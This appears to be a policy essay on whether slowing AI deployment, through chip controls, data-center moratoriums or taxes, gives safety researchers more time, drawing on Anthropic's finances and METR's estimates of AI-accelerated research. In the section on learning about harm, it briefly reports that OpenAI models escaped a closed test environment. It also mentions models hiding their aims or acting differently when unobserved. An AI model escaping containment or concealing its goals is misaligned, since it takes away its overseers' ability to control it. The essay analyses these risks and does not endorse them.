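Huawei's new Ascend 950 does little to change this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that a building planned for about 76,000 of these chips will add 37,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, or roughly half an H100 per chip. The older 910C, which joins two processors in one package, is equivalent to 0.76 of an H100. The measure leaves out improvements in memory, which matter when a model serves customers, so it may understate the 950's usefulness for inference.

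Opponents of selling H200s to China stress how much computing power the sales would add. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would equal 37 sites the size of Horinger. Selling the chips might reduce Huawei's revenue, but China would have the computing power years before any weakening of Huawei made a difference.

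The argument for sales also depends on China neglecting its own chip industry if it could buy abroad. China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before 2022, and in 2025 its regulators told large technology companies to stop buying some of the chips Nvidia made for them. Chinese developers, however, prefer Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI expects them to favor Western chips for training for at least a few years because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

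The controls have probably given Chinese companies more reason to develop domestic chips but made them less able to do so. The second effect is clearly larger for now. That may not last into the 2030s, so a government that used chip controls to gain time for safety work would have to finish the work before then.

### Moratoriums on new data centers

Other proposals would limit computing power in the United States by stopping data center construction. St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centers for a year in August 2025, and Coweta County, Georgia, adopted a temporary ban that year. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction across the country until Congress passed safeguards.

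Residents who support local bans mostly worry about electricity bills, water and noise. The writer Matthew Yglesias sees the bans as the usual local resistance to any large building project and thinks they have little to do with AI. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 15*, takes this view seriously without fully accepting it. If Yglesias is right, residents get what they want when the developer builds in the next county, even though the country ends up with just as much computing power.

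Singapore is the clearest example of such a move. It stopped approving new data centers from 2019 until 2022. Over the following years Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, became one of Asia's fastest-growing data-center markets, though cheap land and power would have drawn some of that construction anyway. Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, now rent capacity in Johor, so Singapore's pause indirectly helped create a way around US chip limits.

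A national moratorium would be harder to avoid, at least for projects that cannot move abroad. Computing power could still grow, because companies can put better chips in the buildings they have. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100 for roughly 1.4 times the electricity. A full data center that replaced its H100s with B200s could do about 75 percent more work on the same power supply.

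Calero objects that a moratorium would slow deployment as much as training and research, since the same data centers serve all three. It would also hold back specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little risk. Society would lose some of the experience with weaker AI that could prepare it for stronger systems.

AI developers would decide how to divide a shortage of computing power between customers and research. If a company uses 60 units for customers and 40 for research, and a moratorium stops it from adding more, it has two ways to respond when customers want another 20. It can raise prices until demand falls back to 60, or it can take 20 units from research. A company that needs revenue would favor its customers, and development would slow. A company that feared losing its lead would protect its research, so an insurer using its models would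 pay more to process each claim, while the next model would still arrive on time.

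## Whether slower deployment gives safety work more time

When chips are scarce, an AI developer has to divide them between serving customers and doing research. Slower deployment takes away some of those customers, which leaves the developer with less money for new models but also with spare computing power it could use for research. Whether people working on AI safety gain time depends partly on which of these effects is larger.

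### How lost sales could delay new models

Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more money for computing power, which sustains the cycle of better models and higher sales. Calero agrees that lower revenue would hinder this cycle, but considers reducing revenue an indirect way to slow capabilities.

Suppose research spending triples each year and a policy permanently lowers it by 10 percent. Spending still triples each year, but from a lower base, so it reaches each later level about five weeks late (log(1/0.9) / log 3 of a year). New models may be delayed by less than that, because chips and algorithms keep improving. The last column below uses the same hypothetical tenfold annual growth in effective training power as the discussion of pauses.

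| Lasting cut in research spending | Delay in spending | Delay in models if chips and algorithms improve as before |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 days | 5 days |
| 10% | 5 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |

The last column is probably too low, since a smaller research budget would also slow the search for better algorithms.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

A 10 percent fall in sales may not cut research spending by 10 percent. Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how the two are related. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*, puts its spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter at $9.9 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most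 of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the computing bill in the first half of the year went to serving customers.

The next table assumes that exactly a third of computing went to customers in the third quarter and the rest to research. It then cuts sales by 10 percent and takes the whole loss out of research computing.

| Billions of dollars, third quarter of 2026 | Actual sales | Sales 10% lower |
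|---|---|---|
| Sales | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Computing power for customers | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Left after serving customers | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| Computing power for research | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Research computing falls by 21 percent, twice the percentage drop in sales, because customers pay far more than it costs to serve them. If research spending triples each year, this drop delays it by two and a half months, compared with five weeks if it fell only as much as sales.

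However, Anthropic would not have to cut research spending to cover the loss. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the quarterly loss in this example is about 1 percent of that. In May it raised $65 billion in one funding round, nearly four times its third-quarter sales. Investors who expected a brake to be temporary could pay for research until the brake ended.

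A lasting slowdown in deployment would be harder for AI companies to withstand than a temporary one. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with about half of it due before 2031. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that these commitments would reduce the company's margins if demand slowed, while its customers can leave at any time. Investors who expected permanently lower sales would pay less for its shares, which would limit its research budget well before it ran out of cash.

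The measures to slow deployment now in force or before Congress are too small to test this. If Anthropic had paid a 3 percent tax on all its third-quarter sales without raising prices, it would have owed about $509 million. The company estimates that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its sales still grew by 47 percent. At that rate of growth, losing 3 percent of sales sets a developer back by about a week. Illinois's therapy ban and New York's protections for public employees would cost developers even less. To reduce developers' sales by 10 percent, a government would need something like a ban on common business uses in a large market, or a tax many times higher than Casar's.

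### AI that developers use themselves

Slowing sales of AI does not restrict a developer's use of AI in its own research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 examining how much this use speeds up the company's work. It reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

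The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

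At 1.9 times the old pace, each year brings an extra 0.9 years' worth of progress. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that extra progress, it contributes 0.72 of a year, or nearly nine months. A lasting 10 percent cut in research spending causes a one-time delay of five weeks, which AI's help would make up in about seven weeks. A 50 percent cut causes a delay of 7.6 months, which AI's help would make up in less than a year. The comparison is rough because it sets spending against benchmark scores, and because sales revenue funds the computing power that AI's help requires.

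METR's figures are also hard for outsiders to check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 after METR counted recent unreleased models. An insurer cannot buy those models yet, so a tax on the insurer's use does not affect them. Casar's 2 percent token charge might cover a developer's own use if the research exemption did not apply, but it would hardly discourage work that the company thinks its future depends on.

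Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. A developer that had to save money would therefore probably protect its research on using AI to improve AI and cut something else.

On November 2, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Eight days later it said that it had, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. If research is speeding up this much, it is leaving less time for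 safety work, and slowing deployment does not restrict that research.

### Where unused computing power would go

If customers used less AI, a developer could give the freed computing power to its researchers. No study appears to have measured whether this happens, so the following is an inference from Anthropic's contracts.

Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion under its commitments in the year to September 2027. Once it has to pay for a chip, using that chip for research costs little more than leaving it idle. If a third of Anthropic's computing power serves customers and they use 10 percent less, 3.3 percent of the total becomes free. Moving that to research would increase research computing by about 5 percent. If computing power triples each year, this would put research about 16 days ahead.

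But Anthropic can cancel some of its computing contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on expensive short-term capacity, which it buys when demand exceeds its long-term supply. Two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. A developer that lost customers would probably cancel contracts like these before cutting its research. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, could then use the chips for its own research.

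The effect of slowing deployment could therefore change over time. In the first months, the developer still has its cash and contracts, and may speed up research by using the computing power that deployment would have used. Lower sales begin to slow research only when contracts expire and investors provide less money. A government that slows deployment to gain time for safety work within the next year might therefore shorten the time available.

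### Learning about harm by using AI

Slower deployment could also give governments time to find out whether AI is harmful before most firms depend on it. Whether waiting works depends on how people discover the harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a government that does not yet know whether a new technology will cause serious damage. The government learns this over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The only drawback of waiting is that people miss the technology's benefits in the meantime, and waiting avoids commitments that would be hard to undo. The best policy in the model is to adopt gradually. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can make slower adoption the better policy.

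Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed one assumption so that people discover harm only by using AI, and are more likely to discover it when they use AI more. In this model, a government that waits learns nothing about harm, so it faces the same uncertainty later.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. The AI has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. The government values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Full adoption in the first period is worth an average of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so it looks like a bad idea.

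But adoption also reveals whether the AI is harmful. If it is, the government stops its use. There is a 70 percent chance that it is safe and people keep using it, so the expected gain in the second period is 0.7 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.63. The expected total over both periods is −0.2 + 0.63 = 0.43. A government that waited would learn nothing, would still expect a loss from adopting in the second period, and so would never adopt, for a total of 0.

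Suppose laboratory tests reveal the answer by the second period even if nobody uses the AI. The government can then wait, avoid the expected loss of 0.2, and still gain the 0.63. The table also shows what happens if nobody can undo adoption, so harmful AI stays in use during the second period.

| | Harm appears only through use | Tests reveal harm without use |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Adopt fully: 0.43, against 0 for waiting | Wait: 0.63, against 0.43 for adopting |
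| Adoption is irreversible | Do not adopt: 0, against −0.38 for adopting | Wait: 0.63, against −0.38 for adopting |

The assumption about learning reverses the answer in the top row but not in the bottom row, because with these numbers the damage from being stuck with harmful AI outweighs the value of learning. If the chance of harm were 20 percent instead of 30, partial adoption would be the best choice in Gans's model even if nobody could undo it.

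Many workplace harms fit Gans's assumption. An insurer may learn that a model wrongly rejects claims from people who write poor English only after the model has handled thousands of real claims. The insurer can stop using the model if it has kept enough claims handlers to do the work. If it dismissed them all in the first month, adoption is much closer to irreversible.

Loss of control fits Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption better. Developers can test for dangerous abilities before selling a model. During one test, OpenAI discovered that its models could escape a closed environment, although the escape affected another company. Waiting for wide use to reveal such a danger would be reckless if the harm could be permanent. Gans mainly had less extreme harms in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker computer security. So it would be a mistake to use Gans's model to argue for releasing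 a system that might escape human control.

The two assumptions can also support a small trial. Gans suggests that when people learn over many periods, a government may allow some early use to gain information, even if it expects a loss at first. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, for example, gathers evidence from real patients without committing the whole state. A uniform tax slows careful trials as much as careless adoption. Gans also points out that a government that chooses delay must make sure someone does the research the delay is for.

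### Time for workers to adjust

Workers can benefit from slower deployment even if safety researchers gain nothing from it. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which automation will eventually replace a fixed share of routine work, and only the speed varies. Displaced workers join a queue for retraining. If the queue is long and wages in other jobs are falling, some give up and leave the labor force permanently.

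Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and the number of workers displaced in the busiest year is roughly:

peak displacement = share eventually automated × speed / 4

If automation eventually displaces 20 percent of a million routine workers, 200,000 people lose their jobs whether the adoption speed is 0.2 or 0.4. At 0.2, adoption takes about 22 years to go from 10 to 90 percent complete, and job losses peak at 10,000 a year. At 0.4, it takes 11 years, and job losses peak at 20,000 a year.

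If retraining programs can place 12,000 people a year, they can handle everyone on the slow path. On the fast path, displacement exceeds their capacity for more than seven years, and about 37,000 people are waiting at the peak. Levy Yeyati finds that firms automate faster than is best for society because they have no reason to consider that they are lengthening the queue for everyone else.

Raising the programs' capacity to 20,000 a year would also remove the queue on the fast path. Better retraining therefore raises the best speed of adoption, and Levy Yeyati advises building that capacity and then letting adoption accelerate. Slowing AI without improving retraining spreads the same losses over more years, which still helps if existing programs can handle the smaller number of workers each year.

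In the model, fast adoption can also raise long-run wages for people who keep working, because fewer workers remain to compete with them. A government that looked only at wages would think the transition had gone well.

Levy Yeyati's conclusion that some slowing is worthwhile depends largely on the assumptions chosen for the model, especially that discouraged workers never return. Research on US towns that lost jobs to Chinese imports supports a weaker version of that last assumption, since employment there stayed low for more than a decade. The model also starts with people who lose a job, but the best evidence on AI so far points to people whom firms never hired. A graduate who cannot find a first job might need a wage subsidy for beginners more than a retraining course.

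This adjustment time is different from time for technical safety work. Even if claims handlers get 22 years to change careers instead of 11, researchers who study whether a model is hiding its aims get no extra time unless the developer also builds its next model later. Some preparation serves both purposes. Courts, schools and regulators need years to learn how AI fails, and they would need that knowledge in a crisis caused by a more capable system. Slower deployment would give them more time but delay their practice with weaker systems. Calero thinks governments may prepare best for unemployment when displacement is just beginning, because people can see the problem and politicians are under pressure to act. Slowing deployment enough to hide the problem could delay that preparation.

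### Human labor as a safeguard

Some researchers see keeping people at work as a form of AI safety in itself. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system seizes power. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can pay less attention to what people want and still function.

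The losses could reinforce one another. A company that needs few workers has less to fear from a strike and can spend its savings on lobbying for laws that let it automate further. A government that can collect most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to invest in its population. Each step may look like an ordinary gain in efficiency, so people may never realize they should object.

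If this is right, a rule that keeps people necessary reduces the danger directly, even if it doesn't delay any new models. The more the institution actually depends on them, the more the rule helps. Illinois's requirement that a therapist hold the conversation preserves that dependence. A rule under which ten claims adjusters approve the work that 100 used to do preserves less of it, because ten people are easier to replace or pressure. A token tax could work against this aim if it grew large enough to replace taxes on wages, since the government would then depend more on AI companies and less on workers.

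The main weakness of such rules is that people need political power to keep them in force. If that power comes from their labor, people may lose the rules as their labor loses value, which is when they need the rules most. New York's legislature twice removed human review of automated decisions while workers still had plenty of bargaining power. Competition between countries adds pressure to drop the rules, because a country that reserves work for people may fall behind one that does not. Voting rights, courts and broad ownership of AI companies could protect people's influence without requiring them to do work that machines do better, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that these protections would also weaken as human participation became less valuable.

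AI companies' own employees have this kind of bargaining power now. More than 1,200 of them signed the July statement on pacing AI research, and executives had reason to listen while they needed those employees to build models. As AI takes over more of the research, employees who refuse to continue will be easier to replace. Laws that slow AI's spread among insurers and hospitals do not protect these employees' bargaining power.

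### If AI already spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly enough to justify drastic measures. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes three stages: inventing AI methods, building useful products, and changing how organizations work. They expect the last stage to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals and insurers have to test systems, settle who is liable and retrain staff, and a better model does not speed up all of this.

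On this view, slowing deployment adds little because society already has time to adapt, and it may do harm by keeping useful AI from people who need it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening defenses against cyberattacks, than restrict development. They also expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to become steadily less necessary, so the two groups disagree about whether supervision will remain real work with real authority.

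Adoption surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor, since most US firms still use AI narrowly or not at all. Sales figures seem to contradict this. Todd calculates that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier.

Heavy use of AI is concentrated, so it can grow rapidly among the largest customers while a typical insurer changes slowly. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Fewer than 12,000 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, and together they supplied 74 percent of that year's revenue. A policy aimed at typical employers could therefore leave most of the revenue that funds research untouched.

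AI laboratories have adopted AI tools much faster than the wider economy. Their programmers know how to use the tools, can test much of the output automatically, and do not need a regulator's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for jobs in the wider economy than for the pace of AI research. Safety researchers may not have long before the next model, even if hospitals take a long time to change their procedures.

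### Who would use the extra time

Extra time reduces risk only if people use it for work they would otherwise have left unfinished. Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical safety work. These estimates depend on which jobs count as safety work, and the number has probably grown since. If 600 people still worked on technical safety, five extra weeks would add about 58 person-years of work, and 7.6 months would add 380.

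A government or donor could get the same 58 person-years by hiring 58 more researchers for a year. At an assumed $500,000 each, including computing power, they would cost $29 million. The 10 percent fall in Anthropic's sales in the earlier example would cost the company $1.7 billion in one quarter, and it might not cause any delay. If the only aim is more technical safety work, paying for it directly looks far cheaper than reducing AI use across the economy.

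Some work takes calendar time however many people do it. Researchers may need the result of one experiment to design the next, legislatures have to debate laws, and inspectors need training and experience. Measuring the extra time in person-years therefore understates its value for these tasks. But a government that slows AI sales has little control over when the extra months come, so it could not time them for the period when safety work is most productive.

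AI tools could let safety researchers do more each month. Carlsmith considers automated safety research essential because human researchers are too few and too slow, but adds that the time available still matters even if AI does most of the work. AI may also help capability research more than safety research. METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers, and a benchmark score is easier to check than whether a model would behave well when unobserved. Suppose AI doubles the speed of capability research and makes safety research 50% faster. Capability progress that used to take a year then takes six months, during which safety researchers complete only what used to take them nine months.

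Developers may not give safety researchers the resources they expect. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received close to that amount, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Other laboratories may behave differently in 2026, but OpenAI's broken promise is a reason not to assume that slower sales would free people and chips for safety work.

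Lower sales could even hurt safety work, because that revenue pays for laboratories' safety teams. Some outside groups may also depend on it. Anthropic's third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations to nonprofits, and if some of that money goes to safety research, a fall in the company's value could reduce that funding. A government that wanted slower deployment to help safety would have to protect this funding, for example by spending part of an AI tax on independent researchers, whereas Casar's bill would spend its revenue on jobs.

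Safety research also has to be put to use. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model's internal numbers. According to Sacra, Anthropic calls it intermediate research and has no plans to deploy it at any laboratory. Tools like this could eventually help inspectors check what developers are running. Another five weeks might improve the prototype, but inspectors could not rely on it until developers agreed to install it or a government required them to.
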